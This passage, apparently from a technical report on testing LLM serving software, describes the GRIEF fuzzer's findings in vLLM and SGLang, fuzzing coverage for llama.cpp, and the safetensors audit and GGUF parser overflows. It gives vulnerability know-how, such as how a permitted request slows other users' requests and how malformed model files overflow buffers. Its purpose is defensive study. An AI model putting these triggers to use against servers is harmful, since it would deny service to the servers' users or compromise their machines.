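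A mistake in this bookkeeping can give one request another's data. AbhiOnGithub, in *[Bugfix] Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, describes a case in vLLM where two requests that would each work alone can conflict. The scheduler finds a cached block that a waiting request can reuse, but the other request can take the block before the first has secured it.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, look for such failures with a fuzzer called GRIEF, released in May 2026. Its input is a trace, a list of client actions with the time of each. A short one might look like this:

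```
 0 ms   SEND     request 1   prompt family A
 4 ms   SEND     request 2   prompt family B
 9 ms   CANCEL   request 1
12 ms   SEND     request 3   prompt family A
```

Requests in the same family have identical prompts, so if the model always picks the most likely token, requests 1 and 3 should produce the same text up to the point where request 1 is cancelled. GRIEF builds each prompt from a shared beginning and an ending specific to the family, which lets it control how much of the cache two requests can share.

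It changes traces in three ways:

- **Timing:** it moves events without changing them. If the cancellation moves from 9 ms to 2 ms, request 1 ends before request 2 arrives, and request 2 may receive its cache blocks.
- **Events:** it adds, deletes or alters actions, for example by replacing the cancellation with a dropped connection.
- **Splicing:** it joins parts of several traces. It then shifts the times, assigns new request numbers and removes any cancellation whose request is missing.

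One form of splicing uses feedback from the server to line up a part of one trace that fills the cache with a part of another that puts the server under heavy load, so that the server has to evict or reuse blocks. GRIEF keeps traces that cause anomalies or high pressure, which it judges by response times, request outcomes, memory use and cache events rather than code coverage.

Timing can also cause memory errors in a server. Cyera found that llama.cpp's server could unload an idle model and free its memory while a request was still using the model's vocabulary. Cyera's researchers found the bug by reading the code and drawing the threads side by side on a timeline. The unloading code should wait until no request is using the model. Inputs like GRIEF's would be well suited to finding such bugs if the tester ran the server with AddressSanitizer.

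### Is a different answer a bug?

GRIEF first checks for problems that a client could observe, such as a timeout, a very late first token, a corrupted answer or cache space that the server never reclaims. None of these proves there is a bug, because a busy server may be slow and batching can change the rounding, and so the answer, as with the matrix products described earlier. GRIEF therefore reruns suspicious traces under controlled conditions.

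If the answers differ, it looks at the first token that changed. Up to that point both runs have the same text, so a small rounding difference should change the choice only if two tokens were almost equally likely. Let *y* be the token from the original run, *y′* the token from the replay, and *L* the logarithm of a token's probability in the replay. GRIEF calculates

Δ = L(y′) − L(y)

and dismisses the difference if *y* is among the *N* likeliest tokens and Δ is below a tolerance ε. Otherwise it reports a bug.

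In one of the paper's examples, a normal run and a disturbed run answer the same word problem, and their answers first differ where the normal run has "times" and the disturbed run has "multiplied". The table applies the rule to this pair with invented probabilities. It assumes each word is one token and uses *N* = 5 and ε = 0.1, since the paper gives no values.

| Replay probability of "times" | Replay probability of "multiplied" | Δ | Result |
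|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.06 | Dismissed as rounding |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 5.52 | Reported as a bug |

This is a sensible way to handle nondeterminism, but it can miss real bugs. If contamination changes the output where two tokens are nearly tied, the change looks like rounding. The replay also has to avoid triggering the fault, because if GRIEF repeated the whole trace and got the same wrong answer, the two outputs would match and the rule would dismiss the case.

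GRIEF also checks the cache itself, using a stream of events from the server. For example, it looks for blocks that have the same identifying hash but different contents, or blocks shared between requests that use different adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a model, and the cached results depend on it. This check can reveal a fault before any answer changes.

GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs, rounded up, or four out of five. With five repeats, a fault that appears in 90% of runs passes this test about 92% of the time, but one that appears in 30% passes only about 3% of the time. Developers receive few false reports, but GRIEF misses many rare timing bugs.

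### What the campaigns found

Zhao and colleagues fuzzed vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10 and two had CVE entries. Their table contains only 13:

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or lack of isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
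| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The confirmed findings add up to the stated 10, so the two missing ones must be unconfirmed. The paper does not explain the difference. The University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, published in July 2026, gives newer totals of 16 vulnerabilities, 10 confirmations and four CVE entries.

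The slowdown in vLLM is the best-documented finding. Eight ordinary clients sent requests throughout the experiment. For 47 minutes, another client repeatedly sent an unusually demanding but permitted request, one at a time.

| Phase | Requests that received a first token | Median wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms |
| During | 16 | 18.8 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold delay, but the medians give 18,800 / 12.1, or about 1,550. The lower figure may come from another run. In *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service*, Zyz3366 (2026) reports that the flaw caused a rise from about 13 ms to about 18 s, a factor of roughly 1,400. All of these ratios understate the harm because they exclude requests that never received a token.

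A trace of the operating system showed that the demanding request added CPU work to the loop that drives every request, and that the system repeatedly suspended this loop while the GPU was idle. Both effects delayed ordinary clients beyond the wait for a long job to finish. According to Zyz3366, vLLM already limits the relevant settings individually. Limiting their combined load, or moving the extra work out of the shared loop, would address the cause more directly.

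GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes, using fewer than 200 traces. SGLang limits the number of adapters in a batch and counts the unmodified model as one of them. Zyz3366 (2026) explains in *SGLang Project (sgl-project) SGLang 0.5.10.post1 Reachable Assertion* that the scheduler did not enforce this limit when it assembled a batch. With a limit of two, a batch could therefore contain requests for adapters A and B and for the unmodified model. An assertion later failed because of the third and stopped the process. The scheduler should enforce the limit and leave the extra request for the next batch.

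The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, and the log showed mostly normal activity just before. GRIEF had saved the full trace of 53 events, and replaying it crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the crash to four conditions that had to occur together, including a nearly full cache and prompts of very different lengths. According to Zyz3366's later report, the missing limit alone is enough to cause it. Reducing the trace to its essential events, as testers do with crashing files, would help show which conditions are necessary.

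The small model allowed many traces per hour and left a powerful GPU far from saturated, so overload does not explain the failures. But the model fits easily on one GPU, so it does not exercise the code that divides larger models among several. The paper also does not compare GRIEF with random traffic or with versions of GRIEF that omit one kind of mutation. It provides good evidence that concurrent traces expose bugs, but not that GRIEF chooses them better than a simpler method would.

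*Fracture*, a small project by botirk38, changes the server's internal tables directly. This reaches unusual states quickly, but some of them may be impossible in normal use, so a tester would still have to find requests that cause the same failure.

### The disputed contamination

Zhao and colleagues found that one user's request could corrupt the answer to another's. They tested this on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with school mathematics problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside an ordinary request and ten times beside a request that triggered the suspected bug. One problem asks for the sum of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but beside the triggering request it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials.

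OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) now marks this flaw as disputed. It quotes a third party who suggests that the server grouped the requests differently, which led to different kernels and rounding. The CVE entry doesn't show that vLLM's developers agreed this was a flaw, since GCVE (2026) lists the database VulDB, not vLLM, as the organisation that assigned it.

Some of the paper's results fit the rounding explanation. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit. If the model had been reading data left over from the trigger request, different texts should have left different data. In two of the three published examples, the disturbed answer first differs from the normal one at a harmless word choice, such as "times" or "multiplied", where two tokens could well be nearly tied. The third fits less obviously, because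 the disturbed run opens with a wrong total, 63, before any reasoning. But 63 is the sum of 48 and 15, both from the same problem, so it need not have come from another request. In another example, the model correctly reached 20 but kept rechecking its work until the output broke off, and the scoring program took the last number, 40, as its answer.

VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* attributes the problem to cache blocks that vLLM reuses without clearing. AjAnubolu (2026) proposed clearing them in *[Bugfix] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, but according to OSV the patch did not fix the problem.

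There is also evidence on the other side. The answers stayed correct when an ordinary request ran alongside, though that request may have had a different length and so produced a different batch. In a related vLLM bug, identical requests gave up to seven different answers in 20 runs, even in a mode designed to make results independent of batching. In *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, parasol-aser suspects that a table kept old block numbers after a shorter request took over its row. Setting the unused entries to zero would remove those numbers. Rounding is a poor explanation for that bug, but the bug is a separate report.

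Repeating the experiment in the batch-independent mode would be a much better test, as would sending a control request with the same length and timing as the trigger. The mode also gives a fuzzer a stricter oracle, because any difference between two identical prompts needs an explanation. However, it uses different code from the normal mode, and vLLM's *[Feature]: Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025) still listed unfinished work, so a tester should run both modes.

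The published evidence that this flaw mixes users' data is weak. The University of Maryland paper states that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another's session, but none of its three examples shows this. The dispute does not affect the evidence for the slowdown or the crash, which does not depend on comparing answers.

### Exposure to untrusted networks

The llama.cpp developers describe the RPC server in its README as a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure" and warn against running it on an open network. Gerganov (2025) added the project's advice on untrusted networks, mentioned earlier, to its security policy in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*. The reporter of one crash first filed a private security report, then refiled it as a public issue after discussion with the maintainers, because the feature was experimental.

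The person who reported the flaw with handle 0 objected to this policy in an advisory for llama.cpp, arguing that the server is part of the official build system and that people use it in production. Arm's *Configure the worker nodes*, a guide to spreading a model over several rented machines, gives an example command that makes the server accept connections on every network interface, whereas the default is the local machine only. The guide tells readers to restrict access to trusted addresses, but a single mistake in those restrictions would expose the server, so fuzzing it is worthwhile even if the maintainers treat the results as ordinary bugs.

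Operators cannot always count on a quick fix. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, disclosed six unpatched flaws in SGLang after attempts at coordination failed. One was an incomplete list of forbidden functions for pickle data sent to the server, similar to the weaknesses in the pickle scanners described earlier.

For the slowdown in vLLM, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* recommends restricting network access. This works for a company's internal server, but a public service has to accept requests from its customers, any of whom could send one that causes the slowdown. Its operator therefore also needs to limit the computing resources a single request can use.

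## Measuring what a fuzzer has covered

A fuzzer that reports no bugs may have tested a program thoroughly, or all its inputs may have failed at the first check. Coverage helps a tester tell which happened. The fuzzing loop already uses coverage to choose inputs, but *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026), a guide from the security company SRLabs, warns that this internal record does not show which functions or branches the fuzzer reached. To find out, the tester compiles the program with a coverage tool, replays the stored corpus and sees which code ran.

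### Functions, lines and branches

Function coverage is the share of functions that ran at least once, and line coverage is the share of lines that did. Branch coverage counts each outcome of a decision separately, so an `if` is fully covered only when its condition has been both true and false.

Function, line and branch coverage can differ widely. SPICE's *code coverage report* (2026), on the fuzzing code of a remote-desktop project, lists coverage of 100% of functions, 81.6% of lines and 52.4% of branches. In one file, the only function counts as covered although just 6 of the 19 lines ran. SRLabs recommends branch coverage, or the similar region coverage, over line coverage.

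Even full branch coverage can miss a bug. This invented function copies a name from a file and adds a zero to mark its end:

```c
char *read_name(const uint8_t *data, uint8_t len) {
    if (len == 0) return NULL;
    uint8_t size = len + 1;       /* room for the final zero: the bug */
    char *name = malloc(size);
    memcpy(name, data, len);
    name[len] = 0;
    return name;
}
```

| Lengths tried | Functions | Lines | Branches | Result |
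|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | Correct |
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Correct |
| 5, 0 and 255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Buffer overflow |

The function adds 1 to the length to get the buffer size and stores the result in an 8-bit number, which can't hold 256. For a length of 255, the size wraps around to 0, and the function copies 255 bytes into a buffer with no room for them. The other 255 possible lengths work. Coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward 255, because a length of 254 runs the same code as a length of 5. Storing the size in a wider type fixes the bug.

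llama.cpp had a real bug of this general kind. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the GGUF parser, since fixed, that could make it read and write outside a buffer.

### Six fuzzers for llama.cpp

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, runs six fuzzers on llama.cpp, and Fuzz Introspector publishes reports on them. It analyses the source code to estimate which functions are reachable from each harness, meaning that the harness could call them directly or through other functions. It then compares these functions with the code that ran. It also counts call sites, the places where one function calls another.

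These figures are for 12 April 2026. A grammar here is a set of rules that restricts a language model's output to a certain form.

| What the fuzzer tests | Functions covered | Functions reachable | Covered / reachable | Call sites never hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model loading | 56 | 1,103 | 5.1% | 98.6% |
| Model loading, "structured" version | 56 | 1,103 | 5.1% | 98.6% |
| Loading and running a model | 232 | 1,521 | 15.3% | 94.0% |
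| Parsing a grammar | 19 | 285 | 6.7% | 82.7% |
| Converting a JSON schema to a grammar | 511 | 675 | 75.7% | 43.2% |
| Applying a chat template | 7 | 17 | 41.2% | 2.1% |

The model-loading fuzzer ought to be among the most useful for security, since model files often come from strangers, but it tested very little code. It never hit 7,580 call sites, and 7,449 of those were behind a single fuzz blocker, a point that the fuzzer's inputs do not get past.

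In a report from 28 November 2025, Fuzz Introspector (2025) located the main blocker in the function that starts loading a model, with the GGUF parser behind it. The model-loading fuzzer had apparently never parsed a GGUF file. By April the tool located the blocker in the code that deletes a model object, and the largest function behind it reserved memory for tensors. Most of the vocabulary code was also untested. Before build b5662, llama.cpp had a serious flaw in that code that let a malicious model file cause a buffer overflow, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025).

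A fault in the two harnesses, or in how they were built, is more likely to be the problem than the fuzzer's inputs. Such a fault would make loading fail whatever the file contains. The structured version covered exactly as many functions, and the inference fuzzer, which loads a model and runs it, got past this point through the same loading function. A tester could check this by giving the harness a small valid model. If coverage stays at about 56 functions, better mutations won't help.

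The inference fuzzer's largest blocker comes just before llama.cpp reserves memory for the tensors, and 5,975 of the 8,990 call sites are behind it. Another 556 are behind a blocker in the function that reads each architecture's settings. Here the files may well be the cause, and a sensible remedy would be the small but complete models recommended earlier for the loader's harness, one for each architecture.

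### Changes between reports

The next table gives covered and reachable functions in five reports.

| Date | Model loading | Inference | Grammar parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 | 55 of 949 | 225 of 1,233 | 17 of 49 |
| 14 December 2025 | 55 of 949 | 222 of 1,238 | 19 of 275 |
| 28 December 2025 | 55 of 974 | 211 of 1,268 | 19 of 275 |
| 10 January 2026 | 55 of 986 | 75 of 1,297 | 19 of 275 |
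| 12 April 2026 | 56 of 1,103 | 232 of 1,521 | 19 of 285 |

In four and a half months, the model-loading fuzzer covered one more function, while the number of reachable functions grew by 154. The April figures are almost eight months old, so the developers may have fixed the harness since then.

A single report can be misleading. Fuzz Introspector counted 211 covered functions for the inference fuzzer on 28 December, but only 75 two weeks later (Fuzz Introspector, 2026). One of the January blockers was inside the GGUF parser, so fewer files were getting through. A change in llama.cpp or a worse corpus could have caused the drop. Coverage had recovered by April.

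The grammar fuzzer's figures are misleading for another reason. Fuzz Introspector (2025) counted two more covered functions in its 14 December report than in November, but the share of reachable functions covered fell from 35% to 7%. The share fell because the analysis now included code for vocabularies and Unicode text, which raised the number of reachable functions from 49 to 275.

### How far to trust the percentages

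Reachability is an estimate because static analysis, which examines code without running it, can't always determine which function an indirect call will run. It may also count calls that the harness's settings rule out. The April report lists dozens of source files for individual model architectures, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, as not reached by any fuzzer. The analysis may have missed indirect calls into some of them, but the fuzzers probably tested little of this code because so few input files got through the loader.

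The percentage that Fuzz Introspector prints is also not simply covered functions divided by reachable ones. For model loading it is 5.53%, which comes from subtracting the functions known to be uncovered:

(1,103 − 1,042) / 1,103 = 5.53%  
56 / 1,103 = 5.08%

Some reachable functions are in neither group, and the first formula in effect treats them as covered. The two methods give similar results for this fuzzer, but they give 71% and 41% for the chat-template fuzzer.

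Function coverage also gives every function equal weight. The fuzzers ran 87 of the 1,942 lines in the function that reads each architecture's settings, but it counts as one covered function, the same as a three-line helper.

The JSON-to-grammar fuzzer has the highest coverage percentage, but most of the code it tests is not specific to llama.cpp. The April report lists 387 functions by source file for this fuzzer, of which 375 belong to a general-purpose JSON library and only six to the file that does the conversion. Despite this coverage, the conversion code has had flaws, including two described in ggml-org's *llama.cpp json-schema-to-grammar Null Pointer Dereference and Stack Overflow Vulnerability*, each with a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-2069* (2026) describes a stack-based buffer overflow in the grammar code, which has its own fuzzer.

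The overall percentage is therefore a poor measure of risk, but the details behind it are useful. Fuzz Introspector's *Identify how well a specific function is fuzzed* explains how to check the coverage of a single function, such as one that is critical for security or changes often. Fuzz Introspector's *OSS-Fuzz guides* show how to list a project's untested functions in order of complexity. For llama.cpp, the April report suggests three new targets, the first of which runs a computation graph on the CPU. Harnesses for all three would make 51% of the project's 5,319 functions reachable, but they would still need inputs that reach those functions.

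### What code coverage leaves out

The counters that a compiler adds to CPU code leave out several things that matter in machine-learning software:

| What they miss | Why | What a tester can record instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | The counters are in the CPU code that starts the kernel | The operators, element types and tensor sizes tried on each device |
| C++ code called from Python | Python's coverage tools record only the Python lines, and ordinary library packages have no counters | C++ coverage, from a library compiled with counters |
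| Generated code | A model compiler writes it while the program runs, usually without counters | Which optimisations changed the graph |
| Data values | A line counts as covered whatever numbers it processes | Whether each argument has been zero, very large, NaN and so on |
| Timing of requests | The counters do not record how requests overlap | The order of events, such as a cancellation before or after another request arrives |

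The last row is why GRIEF, the server fuzzer described above, does not rely on code coverage.

### Format coverage

Code coverage does not record which kinds of file a fuzzer has tried, either. Two quantized types may pass through the same lines of a loader while only one of them triggers a bug. A tester can therefore also record format coverage, the share of a format's features and combinations of features that the fuzzer has tested. For GGUF, four features make a reasonable start:

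| Feature | What to cover | A small selection |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 |
| Type of one extra metadata entry | All 13 types | Text, integer, array |
| Type of the weights | Floating-point and quantized types | F32, F16, Q8_0 |
| Architecture | Every architecture the loader supports | llama, qwen3, gemma3 |

F32 and F16 are 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Q8_0 is a quantized type that stores weights in 8 bits. The small selection gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. A tester could try them all, but the number grows quickly. With 13 metadata types, 20 types of weights and 100 architectures, there would be

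2 × 13 × 20 × 100 = 52,000

combinations, each of which needs a valid model file.

Pairwise testing reduces this number. The tester chooses files so that any two values of different features occur together in at least one file. Nine files are enough for the small selection:

| File | Metadata | Weights | Architecture | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | F32 | llama | 2 |
| 2 | Text | F16 | qwen3 | 3 |
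| 3 | Text | Q8_0 | gemma3 | 3 |
| 4 | Integer | F32 | qwen3 | 3 |
| 5 | Integer | F16 | gemma3 | 2 |
| 6 | Integer | Q8_0 | llama | 3 |
| 7 | Array | F32 | gemma3 | 3 |
| 8 | Array | F16 | llama | 3 |
| 9 | Array | Q8_0 | qwen3 | 2 |

For example, Q8_0 appears with each metadata type, each architecture and both versions. At least nine files are needed, because the three metadata types and three weight types form nine pairs. For the larger selection, the minimum is 20 × 100 = 2,000 files, which is 1/26 of the number of possible combinations.

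Pairwise testing can miss a bug that appears only when three features occur together. The nine files cover only 9 of the 27 combinations of metadata type, weights and architecture. They work best as seeds that the fuzzer can mutate into other combinations.

A combination should count as covered only if the program processes the file as far as the tester intended. Otherwise the model-loading fuzzer could score 100% by generating all nine files, even if the loader never read one. The tester should also keep a separate table of invalid features, such as a retired type number, and check that the loader rejects them. Both tables need updating as the format changes. For example, *llama model loader*, an old copy of llama.cpp's code, labels GGUF version 1 as supported until November 2023, so that version has since moved from the first table to the second.

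### Testing fuzzers on known bugs

Coverage measures how much code a fuzzer ran, but a tester mainly wants to know how many bugs it would find. One way to estimate this is to run the fuzzer on old versions of a program whose bugs are known. Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* for FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer, three of the early library fuzzers described above. The figures below come from the preprint, which was followed by a journal version in 2026.

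The researchers searched the issue trackers of PyTorch and TensorFlow for bugs reported between 2020 and July 2022, checked the results by hand and added 179 TensorFlow security advisories, for a total of 627 bugs. They stopped at July 2022, when DocTer came out, to exclude bugs that the three tools had found. Only 257 of the bugs were in functions that at least one tool could test.

For each of these bugs, they installed an affected release and ran the tools set to 500 tests per function. A bug counted as found if a test's error message or stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the failure) matched the original report.

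| Tool | PyTorch bugs found | TensorFlow bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 8 of 176 (4.5%) | 2 of 43 (4.7%) |
| DeepREL | 7 of 176 (4.0%) | 1 of 43 (2.3%) |
| DocTer | 1 of 134 (0.7%) | 3 of 41 (7.3%) |

Together, the tools found 22 of the 257 bugs and missed 235, or 91%. The six figures in the table also add up to 22, so either no two tools found the same bug or the total includes duplicates.

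Some of the misses have little to do with how well the tools search. DeepREL generated no tests for PyTorch 1.11.0, the release with 50 of its 176 PyTorch bugs. Excluding that release would raise DeepREL's detection rate from 4.0% to 5.6%, which is still low.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues then looked for the reason behind each miss. They analysed DocTer separately from the other two tools, so these totals can count the same bug twice.

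| Reason | Misses |
|---|---|
| The tool could have generated the right input but did not happen to | 119 |
| The bug needed several calls or a special context, such as a compiled model | 100 |
| The tool had no oracle for the failure, such as a wrong result or high memory use | 98 |
| The tool did not try the necessary boundary value or unusual input | 46 |
| Other | 4 |

More running time might help with the first group but would not help with the third, because a tool without a suitable oracle can run the faulty line on the right input and still report nothing. Its coverage would look as good as that of a tool that caught the bug.

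Missing boundary values were the easiest problem to fix. The largest integer that FreeFuzz and DeepREL tried was 1,024, but one TensorFlow function crashed only when given a far larger number, which it should have rejected. The researchers added very large integers and a few other unusual values to all three tools, which together then found 17 more bugs, almost as many as they had found before. This is good evidence that the tools lacked important values, but it overstates how much the added values would help find unknown bugs, because they came from the bug reports in the benchmark.

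The detection rates are also out of date. FlashFuzz ran millions of inputs where these tools ran thousands, and XAMT has a much better oracle for wrong results. The preprint included neither, so its results do not show what share of known bugs a current tool would find.

### Coverage or bugs?

Coverage and bug counts often rise together. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* reports that FuzzGPT ran up to 54% of TensorFlow's lines and 34% of PyTorch's, respectively 36% and 61% more lines than TitanFuzz ran. FuzzGPT's standard version also found 2.5 times as many unique crashes in PyTorch as TitanFuzz. The two tools called about the same number of library functions, so counting those functions would not have shown this difference.

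Coverage is only loosely related to the number of bugs a fuzzer finds. FlashFuzz found more crashes than the fuzzers it was compared with even on TensorFlow, where its coverage was sometimes only marginally higher. A tool can also gain coverage by running a lot of code that contains few bugs.

Bug counts are closer to what testers want but harder to compare, even within one study. In one comparison in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, TransFuzz found 25 crashes in PyTorch 2.6, while the best of the other tools found seven. In another comparison, PathFinder found 24 crashes in PyTorch 2.2 and TransFuzz found 22. PathFinder detects only crashes, while TransFuzz also detects wrong results, so TransFuzz's slightly lower crash count does not make it the weaker tool.

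Known bugs allow a fairer comparison, because every tool has the same bugs to find. However, they include only bugs that somebody reported. Tools based on language models may also have an unfair advantage, since the bug reports could have been in the model's training data. A benchmark for such tools should use bugs reported after the model's training cutoff.

Low coverage figures are the most useful ones for a project trying to improve its own fuzzing. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so the 5% figure for llama.cpp's model loading is strong evidence of a problem even if the true share is 4% or 8%. High coverage is much weaker evidence of safety, so a tester who reaches it should still check that the fuzzer can find a known bug.

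## Why a single security audit goes out of date

In a security audit, outside specialists search a project's code and design for flaws. Their findings stay true of the version they examined, but most readers want to know whether the version they are about to install is safe. For them an audit loses value as the software changes. The argument has five premises:

1. Auditors examine one version for a limited time, so they miss some flaws.
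2. The format and the programs that read it keep changing.
3. Some changes add flaws or break assumptions that the auditors relied on.
4. Repairs are often partial.
5. Copies of the code in other projects receive repairs late or never.

If auditors overlook a flaw, their audit is incomplete from the day it is published, even if nobody finds the flaw for three years. Incomplete fixes and new bugs, however, can make an accurate audit wrong about the current version. A long list of recent CVE entries is therefore weak evidence that an audit has gone out of date until someone works out when each flaw entered the code.

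### The safetensors audit of March 2023

Hugging Face and two partners wanted an outside opinion on safetensors before adopting it as a default format. One partner, the research group EleutherAI, hired the security company Trail of Bits. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) report that two consultants spent 20 to 24 March 2023, two person-weeks in total, examining a single commit (one saved state of the code). They ran code-analysis tools, read the code by hand and wrote tests that generated random models, and made ten findings, none of high severity.

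| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| A file could hold more or less data than its tensors need | Medium | Reject files with extra data |
| Calculations of tensor sizes could overflow | Medium | Check for overflow |
| Few tests used malicious input | Medium | Add tests and checks |
| The code did not compare slices of a tensor with its shape | Low | Compare them |
| Parsers could disagree about duplicate keys | Low | Improve the documentation |
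| Most Python dependencies had no version limits | Low | Set versions |
| A tool for converting PyTorch models could run code hidden in a pickle | Undetermined | Add a warning and a confirmation step |
| Tensors could have a size of zero | Informational | Forbid them, then allow them again |
| Unusual metadata might crash the writer | Informational | Remove the unchecked call |
| Tensors could contain NaN or infinity | Informational | Document this |

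On 26 April the auditors reviewed these responses and counted nine findings as resolved. For duplicate keys and NaN, Hugging Face had changed only the documentation. A user who confirms the warning in the conversion tool can still run an attacker's code. These are defensible choices, but a reader who saw only the count might assume that Hugging Face had fixed all nine faults in the code.

Hugging Face reversed the tenth repair before the final report. The repair made the library reject tensors with a size of zero, but Hugging Face then discovered that PyTorch and other libraries write such tensors. The auditors' random tests had left out these files because the auditors assumed that no tensor has a zero in its shape.

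The library already had fuzzers for loading files and for its Python interface, and its tests ran more than 87% of the lines. But few of the tests supplied bad files, so much of the code for rejecting them had never run. The fuzzers may have missed that a short file lacked data because the program crashed only when it accessed a tensor, after loading had succeeded. Dahlgren and colleagues warn that their own list is not comprehensive, because their time was limited and a testing tool may never generate the rare input that exposes a flaw.

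EleutherAI's announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, makes stronger claims than the audit. It concedes that nobody can prove the absence of flaws, but also states that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The conversion tool could run arbitrary code, but the statement is correct because the auditors left the severity of that flaw open. They did so only because they did not know whether Hugging Face's website used the tool.

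Much of the auditors' advice concerned future versions. They asked for a precise written specification and a shared set of test files, so that independent parsers would accept the same files. They also wanted each file to begin with a signature and a version number. Without a version number, an old parser has no direct way to detect that a file follows newer rules. For a later version, they recommended replacing JSON with a binary layout, since JSON parsers differ in how they handle duplicate keys, large numbers and some text characters.

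### How quickly llama.cpp changes

llama.cpp's developers number their builds, and three dated builds give a rough idea of the pace. The first two dates come from Cyera. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, gives the third.

| Date | Build | Average since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | b7492 | |
| 1 June 2026 | b9445 | 12 a day |
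| 24 November 2026 | b12658 | 18 a day |

The safetensors auditors delivered their final report 44 days after they started work. In 44 days, llama.cpp's build number would rise by 530 to 800. Most builds do not change the GGUF reader or the RPC server, so this increase overstates the change in any one part of the project.

The reader itself has changed a good deal, though. In early 2024 it was in a large file, `ggml.c`, and accepted text of any length. By July 2025 it was in a separate file, `gguf.cpp`, and by May 2026 it limited each piece of text to 1 GiB. An auditor's comments on particular lines from 2024 would no longer match the code. Some of these changes made the reader safer, which also makes an old audit inaccurate, but harmlessly, because it overstates the risk.

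### Repeated flaws in the GGUF reader

On 23 January 2024, Archibald, who worked with the data company Databricks, reported six flaws to the developers. Five were heap overflows, in which the program writes past the end of a block of memory, and the sixth was an unchecked index. He found "almost no bounds checking" in the file reader, and all six flaws arose because it used counts, lengths or type numbers from the file without checking them. The developers merged fixes for all six within a week.

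Cisco's research group Talos had meanwhile found one of the same flaws as Archibald. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) dates its first contact with the developers to 29 January, the day they released the patch. Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* covers a second flaw, in the code for arrays and text, which probably matches another of Archibald's. Separate teams are most likely to find the same flaw when it is easy to find, so this overlap is poor evidence that no harder ones remained.

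Two flaws in the vocabulary code followed in June 2025. GitHub's *Buffer Overflow in llama.cpp via Malicious GGUF Model* (2025) describes the first, the buffer overflow mentioned earlier. The code converted a very large length to a smaller signed integer, which passed a check that the real length would have failed. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a similar confusion between signed and unsigned numbers in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Build b5721 fixed this second flaw, 59 builds after the first fix. After the first fix, someone may have searched the neighbouring code for the same mistake.

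The clearest example of a partial repair involves CVE-2025-53630, the July 2025 overflow in the GGUF parser mentioned earlier. The parser adds up the padded sizes of all tensors to calculate how much memory it needs, and GitHub's *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8* explains that this total could overflow. The developers fixed the flaw, but eight months later NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) recorded another integer overflow in the same function. It describes the new flaw as a bypass of the first fix, which "overlooked some areas". Build b8146 contains the second fix.

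Another part of the calculation was still unsafe. The file reader gets each tensor's size from `ggml_nbytes` before adding it to the total, and the size calculation could itself overflow, as described earlier. A check on the addition cannot catch that, because the size is already wrong by then. Llama.cpp's maintainer Georgi Gerganov published the GitHub advisory, *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), on 18 March.

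| Public since | Cause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The reader trusted counts, lengths and type numbers | Old flaws |
| June 2025 | Large lengths passed checks after a conversion (two flaws) | Unknown |
| July 2025 | The total size of all tensors could overflow | Unknown |
| 12 March 2026 | A similar overflow remained in the same function | Partial repair |
| 18 March 2026 | The size of one tensor could overflow | Unknown, but still present after the July repair |

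It is often unclear how old a flaw is. For the July flaw, OSV lists every earlier build as affected because its record does not identify the change that introduced the mistake. The flaw could date from the first GGUF reader or from the reorganisation that moved the code into `gguf.cpp`. Listing all older builds is a sensible warning to users, but it does not show when the flaw was introduced.

Vulnerabilities can also become public in a different order from their fixes. The `ggml_nbytes` fix is in build b7824. At 12 builds a day, that build dates from the second half of January 2026, about two months before the advisory. The fix therefore came before the one in b8146, although the public learned of it later. The advisory also lists versions before b7437 as affected but b7824 as the patched version, which leaves the status of the builds in between unclear. The CVE record treats everything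 before b7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading.

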